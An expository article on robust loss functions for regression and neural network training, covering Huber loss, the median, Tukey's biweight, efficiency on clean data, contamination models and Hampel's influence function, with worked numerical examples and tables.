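# Robust loss functions in neural network training and what they cost on clean data

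## Loss functions, bad samples and statistical efficiency

A loss function turns the gap between a model's prediction and the correct answer into a number. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights until the average loss over the training samples is small. The loss is usually squared error for predicting quantities and cross-entropy for predicting classes. Both penalize large misses heavily, so a few samples whose recorded answers are badly wrong can change the trained network a good deal. Robust loss functions limit how much any one sample can affect training. Statisticians developed them from the 1960s onwards for much simpler models, and found early that on clean data a robust method often needs more samples than a standard one to reach the same accuracy.

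### The mean, the median and Huber's compromise

Suppose five measurements of the same length are 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2. The mean and the median (the middle value in sorted order) are both 10.0. If someone mistypes the last measurement as 102, the mean rises to 28.36, while the median stays at 10.0.

The mean and median respond so differently because they minimise different losses. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the data, so each value pulls on it in proportion to its distance. At 28.36, the typing error pulls upward with a strength of 73.64, which the four good values balance by lying about 18 units below on average. The median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so every value pulls equally hard regardless of its distance, and the pulls balance when as many values lie above as below.

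Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, measures resistance to bad samples by the breakdown point, the largest share of samples that one can replace with arbitrary values while the estimate stays bounded. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, while the median's is two fifths for five numbers and approaches one half as the sample grows.

In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, first published in 1964, Huber (1992) constructed estimators that lie between the mean and the median. Their loss treats small distances like squared error and large ones like absolute error, switching at a threshold k. With k = 0.5, the typing error's pull on the estimate is limited to 0.5. The estimate moves to 10.075, and would move to the same value if the entry read 1,020. Within eight years, according to *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015), Huber had extended much of the framework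 from single values to regression, the prediction of one quantity from others.

### Three losses for regression

In regression the distance becomes a residual: r = y − ŷ, the target value minus the model's prediction for one sample. The three losses and their derivatives with respect to r are:

- Squared error: r²/2, with derivative r.
- Absolute error: |r|, with derivative +1 for positive residuals and −1 for negative ones. At r = 0 it has a corner and no derivative.
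- Huber loss: r²/2 when |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 when |r| > k. The derivative is r, cut off at −k and k.

The term −k²/2 makes the two pieces of the Huber loss meet at the same height, and their slopes also match there. With k = 1, a residual of 100 gives a derivative of 100 under squared error and 1 under Huber loss and absolute error. A residual of 0.1 gives a derivative of 0.1 under squared error and Huber loss, and 1 under absolute error.

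A loss is Lipschitz if the size of its derivative with respect to the prediction never exceeds some fixed bound. Absolute error and Huber loss are Lipschitz, but squared error is not. *Risk Bounds for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) bases its whole theory of robust training on this condition. Some losses go further, such as Tukey's biweight, whose derivative rises with the residual and then falls back to zero, so a sample with a large enough residual contributes nothing to the gradient. Such a loss is not convex (bowl-shaped), which makes the minimum harder to find.

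Changing the loss can also change what the model estimates. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) gives the standard result that squared error is the maximum-likelihood choice when the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), and absolute error when it follows the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution. Minimizing squared error estimates the mean of the target for a given input, while minimizing absolute error estimates the median. These are equal when the noise is symmetric but differ when the data are skewed, even if every value is correct. For example, if five households earn 20, 25, 30, 35 and 140 thousand a year, the mean is 50 thousand and the median is 30 thousand. Forecasting total income requires the mean, and collecting more data would not correct a forecast based on the median.

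Huber loss falls in between here too, depending on its threshold. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives the trade-off for networks with heavy-tailed noise. Raising the threshold k reduces the bias but increases the random error, because the loss comes closer to squared error. A common rule, which *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) repeats, sets k at a few times the typical size of the noise. That size is usually unknown, and Loh warns that a poor guess can waste a lot of data.

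### What one sample does to a network

A network is a function f(x) of its input x, and its shape depends on the weights. For a single sample the chain rule gives

gradient of the loss = −ψ(r) × ∇f(x)

where ψ is the derivative from the list above and ∇f(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. The first factor depends on how wrong the prediction is. The second depends on the input and the current weights, and the choice of loss does not enter into it. A robust loss therefore puts a ceiling on ψ(r) and leaves ∇f(x) as large as it was.

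With a single weight, f(x) = wx, the second factor is x. A sample with input 1 and residual 100 contributes a gradient of size 100 under squared error and of size 1 under Huber loss with k = 1. If the input is mistakenly recorded as 1,000 and the residual is still 100, the Huber gradient is 1,000. Loh shows that, in linear regression generally, the influence of one sample on the fitted coefficients is likewise the product of a residual factor and a position factor, and a bounded ψ limits only the residual factor.

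Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, traces the split through backpropagation, the layer-by-layer computation of the gradient. For a weight in the first layer, the gradient is the input value times an error term that comes back from the later layers. An extreme input can make this product arbitrarily large unless the error term shrinks fast enough to compensate. This can happen with a ReLU unit, which outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. If the extreme input pushes the sum below zero, no gradient comes back through that unit. The damage from a bad input therefore depends on the architecture and the current weights, and Werner uses simulations to study the general case.

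A ceiling on ψ limits a bad sample's pull in each training step, but the pull can add up over many steps. Werner argues that if training never stops, one arbitrarily bad target can drive a network's weights to infinity under Huber loss as well as under squared error, because the pull never fades. This seems too strong as a general claim, since it leaves out the clean samples, which pull back; in the five-number example, they stop the Huber estimate at 10.075. But clean samples pull back only when their own predictions move. If a network is flexible enough to change its output at the bad sample and hardly anywhere else, the clean samples offer little resistance, and training can continue until the network fits the bad target exactly.

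Gradient clipping is a common safeguard against unstable training. Unlike a robust loss, it usually acts on the average gradient of a batch, which it shortens if its length exceeds a limit. When one bad sample dominates that average, clipping reduces the size of the step but not the sample's influence on its direction.

### Cross-entropy and confident contradiction

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If the network gives the label a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. If someone mislabels a clear picture of a cat as a dog and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.0001, the loss is about 9.2, more than 900 times as much, although the network is right.

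The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p, which is −10,000 here and grows in size without limit as p approaches zero. The derivative with respect to the labelled class's score is p − 1, whose size never exceeds 1. This bound does not help much, because the derivative for the mislabelled cat is still nearly 1 in size, compared with 0.01 for the well-fitted sample. Once a network classifies most of the clean samples correctly, a small share of wrong labels can supply much of the remaining gradient.

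*Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2020 result by Menon and colleagues that, in a linear model, clipping the gradient with respect to the weights is equivalent to clipping the loss's derivative with respect to the scores, and outliers keep their influence. Menon and colleagues instead clipped the derivative with respect to the predicted probability of the given label, which reduces the influence of labels to which the network assigns very low probability. Absolute error on the class probabilities is also robust to wrong labels, but it trains classifiers less effectively.

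### Which bad samples a change of loss can address

Heavy-tailed noise is the mildest case because the samples all come from the right distribution, but extreme values are common enough that only low moments, such as the variance, are finite. *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2022) studies noise of this kind. If only the variance is finite, the largest error among 10,000 samples can be on the order of 100 times the typical one. A robust loss is well suited to such noise. In the analysis of *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014), the noise affects the estimate through the derivative of the loss at each noise value. Heavy tails make those derivatives large under squared error, while a loss that grows almost linearly keeps them bounded.

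Gross errors in the targets, such as those caused by typing mistakes, broken sensors or mixed-up units, come from outside the clean distribution. They are usually described with Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from the clean distribution and a fraction ε from an unknown bad one. If 1% of the values are too high by 1,000, the mean is 10 too high, and collecting more data of the same quality does not reduce this error. As Loh points out, deleting the outliers first can be difficult, because they can be hard to recognise without a fairly robust fit to compare them with, and several together can hide one another. Bounding the derivative of the loss limits the influence of each bad target without anyone having to identify it.

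A class label is either right or wrong, so the size of the loss on a wrong label depends only on the network's confidence. Ye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of label noise: symmetric noise, where a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes; asymmetric noise, where some confusions are more likely than others; and noise that depends on the individual input, as when annotators often mislabel blurred pictures. A different loss can help as long as the true class remains the most common label for each kind of input. If most pictures of one breed of cat are labelled "dog", the error can't be detected from the data alone, whatever the loss function.

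Robust losses mostly can't protect against corrupted inputs, as the gradient formula shows. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, recall the classical result that corrupting one sample in both input and target can have an unbounded effect on linear regression with Huber loss or absolute error. They keep the Huber loss but first filter out samples with outlying inputs. Losses such as Tukey's biweight can instead ignore a sample entirely when its residual is large. Errors scattered across individual input values are even harder to handle. If each of 50 input values has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 64% of the samples contain at least one error, so clean samples are no longer the majority.

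In deliberate poisoning, an attacker alters the data before training begins. The contamination model assumes that bad samples are random draws, but an attacker can look at the clean data first and then choose which samples to change and how. Loh treats this as a separate, stronger model. A robust loss limits what the attacker gains from a few absurd targets, but not from altered inputs. Werner notes that robust statistics usually assumes that a few samples change by any amount, whereas poisoning attacks often spread a limited total change over the whole training set. These small changes don't produce the large residuals that a robust loss cuts off.

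### Three meanings of lost efficiency

Relative efficiency compares two estimators of the same quantity by the ratio of their large-sample variances, where variance measures how much an estimate would scatter across fresh datasets. For ordinary estimators, variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the ratio also shows how many samples one estimator needs to match the other. An estimator with a relative efficiency of 80% needs 100 samples to match the better one with 80. The classical drawback of robust estimators is that they are less efficient on clean data. With Gaussian noise, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than the mean, and the median and Huber's estimator each lose a fixed percentage of efficiency relative to it.

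Papers on neural networks often compare rates of convergence instead, meaning the power of the sample size n at which the error shrinks. If one method's error falls like n^(−1/2) and another's like n^(−1/4), halving the error takes 4 times the data for the first and 16 times for the second. Unlike a fixed percentage difference in efficiency, this gap widens as n grows. Fan and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed noise, networks trained with squared error converge more slowly than networks trained with a Huber loss whose threshold is tuned to the problem. In linear models, the two losses have the same rate as long as the noise has a finite variance.

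Optimisation speed is the number of training steps it takes to get close to the minimum on a given set of data. Gokcesu and Gokcesu (2021), in *Generalized Huber Loss for Robust Learning and its Efficient Minimization*, attribute the fast learning of squared error to its strong convexity, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. For example, a single prediction might start 100 away from its target and move by 0.1 times the derivative at each step. Squared error removes a tenth of the remaining distance at each step and comes within 0.1 after 66 steps. Absolute error moves the prediction by 0.1 each time and takes 999 steps, after which the prediction can keep oscillating around the target unless the step size shrinks. Huber loss with k = 1 settles smoothly at the end but also moves the prediction by only 0.1 per step for the first 990 steps. Longer training or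 a better step size can overcome this slowness, whereas an estimator's larger variance or slower rate of convergence takes more data to overcome.

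## The exact trade-off when estimating a single value

When the task is to estimate one number from repeated measurements, statisticians can calculate exactly how much accuracy a robust loss gives up on clean data. More than a century ago, they were already arguing about whether this trade-off was worthwhile. Their question was how to measure the spread of a set of observations. The mean deviation is the average absolute distance from the centre, while the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance. Huber (2002) recounts in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* that in 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington noted that the mean deviation can work better in practice than the supposedly optimal standard deviation.

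Fisher (1920), in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation*, defended the standard deviation. If the data are exactly normal, the mean deviation has a relative efficiency of 88%, so it needs about 114 observations to be as precise as the standard deviation is with 100. According to David (1998), in *Early Sample Measures of Variability*, Fisher also proved that no other statistic adds information about the spread once the standard deviation of a normal sample is known.

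In 1960 John Tukey studied almost normal data by mixing values from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, with a small share from N(0,9), which is three times as wide. Tukey calculated that a share of 0.8% was enough to make the mean deviation more efficient than the standard deviation. The true figure is lower, at 0.175%, according to *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014). Such a small share matters because the variance of the standard deviation depends on the fourth powers of the data, and the fourth power of a value from N(0,9) is on average 81 times that of a value from N(0,1). At 1% contamination, which nobody could reliably detect by looking at the sample, the paper's formulas imply that the standard deviation needs 44% more data than the mean deviation to be equally precise.

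The mean deviation is not robust either, since one large enough error can still move it any distance. Some estimators of the centre of the data do limit how far such an error can move them, and one formula gives the accuracy each loses on clean data.

### The variance formula

Suppose that the estimate T minimises the sum of the losses ρ(x − T) over n measurements x. At the minimum the derivatives cancel, so the sum of ψ(x − T) is zero, where ψ is the derivative of ρ. If T is close to the true centre θ, a straight-line approximation to ψ gives

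T − θ ≈ (average of ψ(x − θ)) / (average of ψ′(x − θ)).

When the noise is symmetric around θ, the numerator has mean zero and variance E[ψ²]/n. The denominator settles down to E[ψ′] as n grows. The variance of T is therefore about V/n, with

V = E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])².

*Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) states the conditions under which this holds. The numerator measures how much the pull varies from sample to sample, and the denominator measures how fast the total pull changes as the estimate moves away from the centre. Cutting off large residuals reduces both, so whether it helps depends on the noise.

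V is at least 1/I, where I is the Fisher information, the average of (f′/f)² for noise with density f. *Optimal convex M-estimation via score matching* (Feng, Kao and colleagues, 2024) derives this limit in one line from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. An estimator reaches the limit only if ψ is proportional to −f′/f, which statisticians call the score. The score is proportional to the residual for normal noise and constant in size for Laplace noise, so squared error is best for normal noise and absolute error is best for Laplace noise.

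With clean N(0,1) data, the formula gives the following:

- The mean has ψ = r and ψ′ = 1, so V = 1.
- The median has ψ = ±1, so E[ψ²] = 1. The derivative of ψ is zero everywhere except at the jump, and one has to work out directly how the total pull changes. Moving the estimate by a small distance h carries a share f(0)h of the samples from one side to the other, and each of them changes its pull by 2. The denominator is therefore (2f(0))², and V = 1/(4f(0)²) = π/2, or about 1.57. The efficiency is 2/π, about 64%.
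- Huber's estimator has ψ′ = 1 inside the threshold and 0 outside. Writing φ for the normal density and Φ for the probability below a given value, E[ψ′] = 2Φ(k) − 1 and E[ψ²] = 2Φ(k) − 1 − 2kφ(k) + 2k²Φ(−k). At k = 1.345 these are 0.8214 and 0.7102, which gives V = 1.053 and an efficiency of 95%.

Laplace had found the result for the median by 1818. David reports, in modern notation, that the median is more precise than the mean when f(0) > 1/(2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Equivalently, 1/(4f(0)²) must be less than σ². For Huber's estimator, *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (2026) gives an equivalent expression and proves that the variance falls steadily from π/2 at k = 0 toward 1 as k grows.

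A 5% loss of efficiency is small in practice. Huber reports Tukey's view that users of statistics hardly need to distinguish between 90% and 100% efficiency, although people who design the methods should care about half a percent.

### What a little contamination does

The same formula covers Tukey's mixture, in which a fraction ε of the data comes from N(0,9). The mean's variance is (1 − ε) + 9ε, or 1 + 8ε. For the median, the density at the centre is multiplied by 1 − 2ε/3, so V = (π/2)/(1 − 2ε/3)². For Huber's estimator, E[ψ²] and E[ψ′] are each averaged over the two components before the formula is applied. Samples from N(0,9) have E[ψ²] = 1.386 and E[ψ′] = 0.346. At ε = 0.05, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.710 + 0.05 × 1.386 = 0.744, the denominator is (0.95 × 0.821 + 0.05 × 0.346)² = 0.636, and V = 1.17.

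| Share from N(0,9) | Mean | Huber, k = 1.345 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 1% | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.59 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.17 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.30 | 1.80 |

Huber's estimator needs less data than the mean once contamination exceeds about 0.9%. The mean needs 5% less data than Huber's estimator when the data are clean, but 39% more at 10% contamination. The median is a poor choice here because it matches the mean only at about 10% contamination and needs much more data than Huber's estimator in every row.

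Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected estimates from several fields and concluded that 5% to 10% of values in real data are usually wrong. A spot check of medical records in one clinic found 8% to 12%. Readings of seismograms had 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected ones, while a set of about 3,000 industrial measurements appeared to have none. These figures come from the 1960s and early 1970s, when people copied much of their data by hand, so they are only a loose guide to modern datasets. Even without copying errors, Hampel noted, long series of careful measurements tend to have slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. Under the distributions that fit them, the mean is only 80% to 93% efficient.

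Hampel also reanalyzed a small dataset that textbooks had long used as an example of normally distributed data. It consists of ten differences between the effects of two sleeping drugs. Nine lie between 0.0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, the median is 1.30 and a version of Huber's estimator gives 1.38. All the robust estimates Hampel tried lie between 1.24 and 1.40. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.70 to 2.46. An approximate interval based on a trimmed mean, which drops the top and bottom 20% of the values before averaging, runs from 0.87 to 1.79 and is about half as long.

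### Huber's minimax theorem

Contamination can also come from distributions other than N(0,9). Huber (1964) assumed that a fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from N(0,1) and a fraction ε from any distribution symmetric around the same centre. He looked for the ψ that minimises the largest V such contamination can produce. For the mean, this maximum is infinite. Huber proved that the best ψ is the derivative of the Huber loss, with a threshold k that depends only on ε.

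The proof treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the contamination. A statistician who knew the resulting distribution could get the variance down to 1/I, where I is the distribution's Fisher information, so the opponent wants to make I as small as possible. The opponent can add probability anywhere but can't remove any, because the clean samples are still there.

Under N(0,1) the score at x is x, so samples far from the centre have the largest squared scores. The opponent should put the extra probability there, which makes the density fall more slowly and so lowers the score. The best use of a limited amount of probability is to hold the score constant at k from x = k outwards. A constant score means that the log density falls linearly, so the tail is exponential. An even heavier tail would have lower scores far out, but it would take probability from closer in, where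 the density would then have to fall more steeply. Because the scores are squared, this would increase the total. Huber wrote that the result surprised him because he had expected much heavier tails.

The least favourable density is therefore normal in the middle and exponential outside. Apart from a constant, its negative logarithm is the Huber loss, x²/2 for |x| ≤ k and k|x| − k²/2 for |x| > k, so Huber's estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimator for the worst case. Any other symmetric contamination of the same size gives the estimator the same variance or a smaller one, because a bad sample beyond the threshold already adds the most it can, k², to the numerator of V and nothing to the denominator.

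The link between ε and k follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Each exponential tail has an area of φ(k)/k before the factor 1 − ε, so

(1 − ε) × [2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k] = 1.

At k = 1.345 the bracket is 0.8214 + 0.2401 = 1.0615, which gives ε = 5.8%. People usually justify this popular threshold by its 95% efficiency, but it is also the best protection against 5.8% symmetric contamination. At that level of contamination, the variance is at most 1.29, however extreme the bad values are, and it is 1.19 if they come from N(0,9).

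### Hampel's limit on influence

Frank Hampel arrived at the same estimator by asking a different question. The influence function describes how much a tiny amount of data added at the point x changes an estimate, relative to the amount added. For an estimator whose loss has derivative ψ and a true centre of zero, it equals ψ(x)/E[ψ′]. Adding one sample to n others moves the estimate by about this value divided by n. Adding a single measurement of 100 to 1,000 clean ones moves the mean by about 0.1, Huber's estimate with k = 1.345 by about 0.0016, and the median by about 0.0013.

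The variance V is the average of the squared influence over the clean data. An estimator's robustness depends on the largest influence any single value can have, which Hampel called the gross-error sensitivity. Hampel's problem was to find the estimator with the smallest variance on clean data among those whose gross-error sensitivity stays below a given cap.

The proof is short, and the lecture notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (UBC, 2015) set it out in full. Multiplying ψ by a constant does not change the estimate, so one can scale it to make E[ψ′] = 1. Then ψ is itself the influence function and V = E[ψ²]. With normal data, integration by parts shows that E[xψ(x)] also equals 1. For any constant β,

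E[(ψ(x) − βx)²] = E[ψ²] − 2β + β².

The last two terms do not depend on ψ, so the variance is smallest when ψ is as close as possible to the line βx without exceeding the cap. The closest such ψ follows the line until it reaches the cap and then stays level, which is the derivative of the Huber loss up to scale. The largest influence is k/(2Φ(k) − 1).

| Threshold k | Efficiency on clean data | Largest influence | Contamination for which k is minimax |
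|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 64% | 1.25 | limit of 100% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 1.31 | 44% |
| 1 | 90% | 1.46 | 14% |
| 1.345 | 95% | 1.64 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 99% | 2.10 | 0.8% |
| no limit (mean) | 100% | unbounded | 0% |

Most of the protection requires only a small loss of efficiency. Going from the mean to k = 2 lowers efficiency by 1% and caps the influence, which was unlimited, at about 2. Going from k = 1.345 to the median lowers the cap by 23% but raises the variance by 49%. No estimator of this type can have a cap below the median's 1.25.

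The UBC notes also connect the two theorems. If γ is the largest influence, the worst variance under a fraction ε of symmetric contamination is V/(1 − ε) + εγ²/(1 − ε)². Huber's criterion is therefore a weighted sum of the two quantities that Hampel traded off. For k = 1.345 and 5% contamination, it is 1.108 + 0.149, or about 1.26. The notes nevertheless describe Hampel's problem as having "a deep statistical meaning" and Huber's as "just a nice mathematical elaboration". This criticism is fair in one respect, because Huber's version needs the contamination to be symmetric.

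Hampel's theorem concerns a vanishingly small amount of bad data. In simulations with larger amounts, *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) compares the Huber loss with two smoother convex losses tuned to the same efficiency. The Huber loss was the least sensitive at every level of contamination. Sensitivity depended on the share of bad samples and barely on the total number of samples, which was 500, 1,000 or 2,000.

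The median looks worse when many values change slightly, as with rounding. Its influence function jumps from −1.25 to 1.25 at the centre, so a tiny shift in a central value can have a comparatively large effect. The steepest slope of the influence function is 1 for the mean and 1.22 for Huber's estimator with k = 1.345, but infinite for the median. *Optimal tradeoffs between variance and sensitivity, via Hellinger-Kantorovich geometry* (2026) uses a measure of sensitivity that behaves similarly, tending to 1 as the threshold grows and increasing without limit as the threshold goes to zero.

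### Errors on one side

Symmetric errors cancel on average, but many real errors go mostly in one direction. A blocked sensor may always read too low, and a misplaced decimal point may always make a number too large. Such errors bias the estimate, and more data does not remove the bias. With 5% of the values extremely high, the median of N(0,1) data ends up 0.066 too high and Huber's estimate with k = 1.345 ends up 0.086 too high. Huber's 1964 paper also covers this case and shows that the median has the smallest possible worst-case bias.

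For a small sample, the bias hardly matters next to the random scatter. With 100 values, the standard error of Huber's estimate is about 0.11 under this contamination. With 10,000 values it is 0.011, and the bias is almost eight times as large. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, show what this does to confidence intervals. They drew 10,000 normal samples for each setting, replaced a share of the values with 4.0, and calculated the usual 95% interval around Huber's estimate with k = 1.345. This is how often the interval contained the true centre:

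| Share of values at 4.0 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 92% | 88% | 82% |
| 10% | 91% | 84% | 67% | 39% |
| 20% | 82% | 45% | 8% | 0% |

The intervals get shorter as n grows, but they converge on the wrong value. Fraiman and colleagues looked for the estimator that gives the shortest intervals with a guaranteed coverage of 95%, allowing contamination of any shape. It is almost exactly a Huber estimator whose threshold k depends on the sample size. With 5% contamination, the best k is 1.158 for 20 samples and 0.552 for 500. With 10%, it is 0.786 for 20 samples and 0.336 for 500. A threshold of 1.345 is therefore too high for large datasets with one-sided errors, and the median's low efficiency matters less as the sample grows.

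Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, handled the same difficulty by letting the asymmetry shrink as the sample grows, so that bias and scatter stay comparable. He obtained a minimax theorem like Huber's, with mean squared error in place of variance. The theorem is less helpful for a dataset whose error rate stays the same as it grows.

The breakdown point does not distinguish between these cases, because it only measures how much contamination it takes to make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. A lemma by Fraiman and colleagues implies that Huber's estimator of a single value, with a known noise scale, has a bounded bias for any contamination below one half. By this measure it is as safe as the median, whatever its threshold. But an estimate can be badly wrong at contamination far below the breakdown point, as the intervals above were. Huber wrote that insisting uncritically on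 a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as using a method with one below 5%.

### Choosing the threshold when the noise level is unknown

The values of k so far assume noise with a standard deviation of 1. In general, the threshold is k times the standard deviation σ, which someone has to know or estimate. For lengths in centimetres with σ = 1, a threshold of 1.345 gives 95% efficiency on clean data. If someone converts the data to millimetres but leaves the threshold alone, σ becomes 10, the threshold is only 0.13 standard deviations, and efficiency drops to 68%, close to the median's. Converting to metres instead makes the threshold 134.5 standard deviations, and the estimator offers almost no more protection than the mean until an error is enormous. Squared error and absolute error do not have this problem, because neither has a threshold.

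The ordinary standard deviation is the wrong measure of spread for contaminated data because outliers inflate it. In the earlier example of five measurements, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and a mistyped 102, the standard deviation is 41. A threshold of 1.345 times this is 55, which gives a Huber estimate of 23.7. A robust alternative is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.483 makes it match σ for normal data. In this example the scaled value is 0.148, which lowers the threshold to 0.2 and gives an estimate of 10.0.

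Collins studied versions of Huber's estimator that take the scale from the median absolute deviation, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data), or Huber's joint fit of centre and scale. For regression, Loh describes a criterion of Huber's that is convex in the coefficients and the scale together, so a single minimisation finds both.

Feng and colleagues estimate the noise distribution from the residuals of a preliminary fit, then calculate the convex loss that gives the estimate the smallest variance under that distribution, so they don't have to choose a threshold. For Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance, the best convex loss closely resembles the Huber loss and achieves more than 87% of the efficiency of an estimator based on the exact noise distribution.

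### From a single value to regression

The efficiency figures also apply to linear regression with a fixed number of coefficients. As Feng and colleagues explain, when the noise is independent of the inputs, the large-sample covariance of the estimated coefficients is V times a matrix that depends only on the inputs. A Huber regression with k = 1.345 is therefore also 95% efficient under normal noise. The ranking of losses by efficiency can change when the number of coefficients is large compared with the number of samples.

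The cap on influence does not carry over to regression. There, a sample's influence is proportional to ψ(r) times its input, so an extreme input can have any amount of influence even under absolute error. Statisticians have responded by giving less weight to samples with outlying inputs. The estimators of this kind that Loh describes cap influence, but the cap cannot be arbitrarily low. With p inputs and normal noise, the largest influence is at least 1.25p divided by the average length of the input vector. For p independent inputs with variance 1, this bound grows roughly like the square root of p.

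Skewed noise raises a different problem because the mean and median differ. For example, waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 have a median of 0.693. The sample mean and sample median have the same large-sample variance here, so each has a standard error of 0.1 with 100 observations and 0.01 with 10,000. More data doesn't shrink the gap of 0.307 between the true mean and median. Huber's estimator with k = 1.345 converges to about 0.893, between the median and the mean.

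Whether the gap counts as an error depends on what one wants to know. Hampel argued that people often don't need the expected value of their observations, mistakes included, and would rather know where most of the data lies. In that case the robust estimate is closer to the target. Hampel made an exception for estimating the average of quantities that really do vary widely, such as incomes. The extreme values belong in that average, and Hampel's only advice was to pay close attention to the tails and otherwise "hope and pray".

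### Losses that ignore very large residuals

Under the Huber loss, a value that is obviously wrong still pulls with full strength k. Tukey's biweight lets the pull die away. Its derivative is

ψ(r) = r(1 − r²/c²)² for |r| < c, and 0 beyond.

With c = 4.685 it is 95% efficient on clean normal data, the same as the Huber loss with k = 1.345. The variance formula shows where the two differ when 10% of the data are bad:

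| Where the bad 10% lie | Huber, k = 1.345 | Biweight, c = 4.685 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread as N(0,9) | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Far out on both sides | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Half at −3, half at +3 | 1.50 | 1.70 |

When the outliers are far away, the biweight drops them, so the only loss is the 10% of the sample they made up. Even if they all lie on one side, they cause no bias, provided the estimate starts among the good data. When the bad values lie around three standard deviations from the centre, the biweight does worse than the Huber loss. Its derivative ψ is falling there, so ψ′ is negative and reduces the denominator of V. Huber criticised the biweight for descending too steeply and preferred an earlier design of Hampel's, in which the pull rises, stays level and then declines slowly to zero.

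Simulations at Princeton in the early 1970s compared about 70 estimators under about 20 distributions and several sample sizes. As Hampel reports, estimators of the Huber type did well in general, but with distant outliers they lost efficiency unnecessarily compared with estimators that reduce an outlier's influence to zero as it gets farther away. Later runs included the traditional method of deleting outliers by a fixed rule and averaging the rest. It matched the best methods when the outliers were clearly separate from the other data. When the noise had slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, deletion was considerably worse than many robust estimators, because no sharp line divided good values from bad ones.

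A loss that ignores large residuals is not convex, so there can be several local minima or flat stretches. In the example of the five measurements, c is 4.685 × 0.148, or about 0.7. If a minimisation starts from the mean, 28.36, the estimate never moves, because every measurement is more than 18 away and all the derivatives are zero. If it starts at 102, it also stays there, at a local minimum that fits the typing error perfectly. If it starts from the median, it goes to 9.95, the centre of the four good values.

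When estimating a single value, the median is an easy and safe starting point for minimising a non-convex loss. For linear regression, Loh describes a procedure that first fits the coefficients by another method, then robustly estimates the scale of the residuals, and then minimises the non-convex loss. A convex loss doesn't need these preliminary steps, because every local minimum is a global one. Feng and colleagues found that even for Cauchy noise, which has very heavy tails, the best convex loss achieves more than 87% of the attainable efficiency.

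## Objectives with an ℓ1-penalised correction for each sample

Squared error can also produce Huber's estimator, provided that each sample gets an extra variable that can absorb part of its residual. The training objective is then the sum over all samples of

½(r − d)² + λ|d|,

where r is the sample's residual and d its correction. Without the penalty, every correction could equal its residual, and the objective would be zero for any model, good or bad. The penalty charges each correction in proportion to its size, which keeps most of them at exactly zero. Mathematicians call the sum of the sizes the ℓ1 norm. The nonzero corrections also serve as a list of suspect samples.

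### From corrections to the Huber loss

For a fixed model, each correction appears in only one term of the sum, so one can minimise over each d separately. Suppose that r is positive. A negative d would make both parts of the term larger, so d must be zero or positive. Raising d slightly saves r − d per unit in the squared part and costs λ per unit in the penalty. If r is at most λ, the saving never exceeds the cost, so d stays at zero and the sample contributes r²/2. If r is larger than λ, it pays to raise d until the remaining residual has come down to λ. Then d = r − λ, and the sample contributes

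λ²/2 + λ(r − λ) = λr − λ²/2.

Negative residuals work the same way with the signs reversed. The result is exactly the Huber loss with threshold k = λ.

For the five lengths 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and a mistyped 102, with λ = 0.5, a correction of 91.425 reduces the mistyped value to 10.575, and the other four values are unchanged. The mean of the corrected values is 10.075, the same as Huber's estimate with k = 0.5.

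*Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) names a 2001 paper by Sardy and colleagues as the earliest known reference for this equivalence. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) credits it to Gannaz (2006) and Antoniadis (2007), and proves a slightly more general version that also covers Huber's joint fit of the coefficients and the noise scale. *Out-of-sample error estimate for robust M-estimators with convex penalty* (2020) calls the equivalence well known and adds that the samples with nonzero corrections are exactly those on the linear part of the Huber loss.

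Because of this equivalence, the corrections share the Huber loss's efficiency on clean data and its weakness against extreme inputs. She and Owen demonstrate the weakness on an artificial dataset of 75 cases, a standard test for outlier detection. The first ten cases are outliers with extreme inputs, and their targets are off by 10. The ℓ1-penalised fit gave all ten a correction of zero, and gave corrections between −7.6 and −9.7 to four good cases that also had extreme inputs. No choice of λ fixed this.

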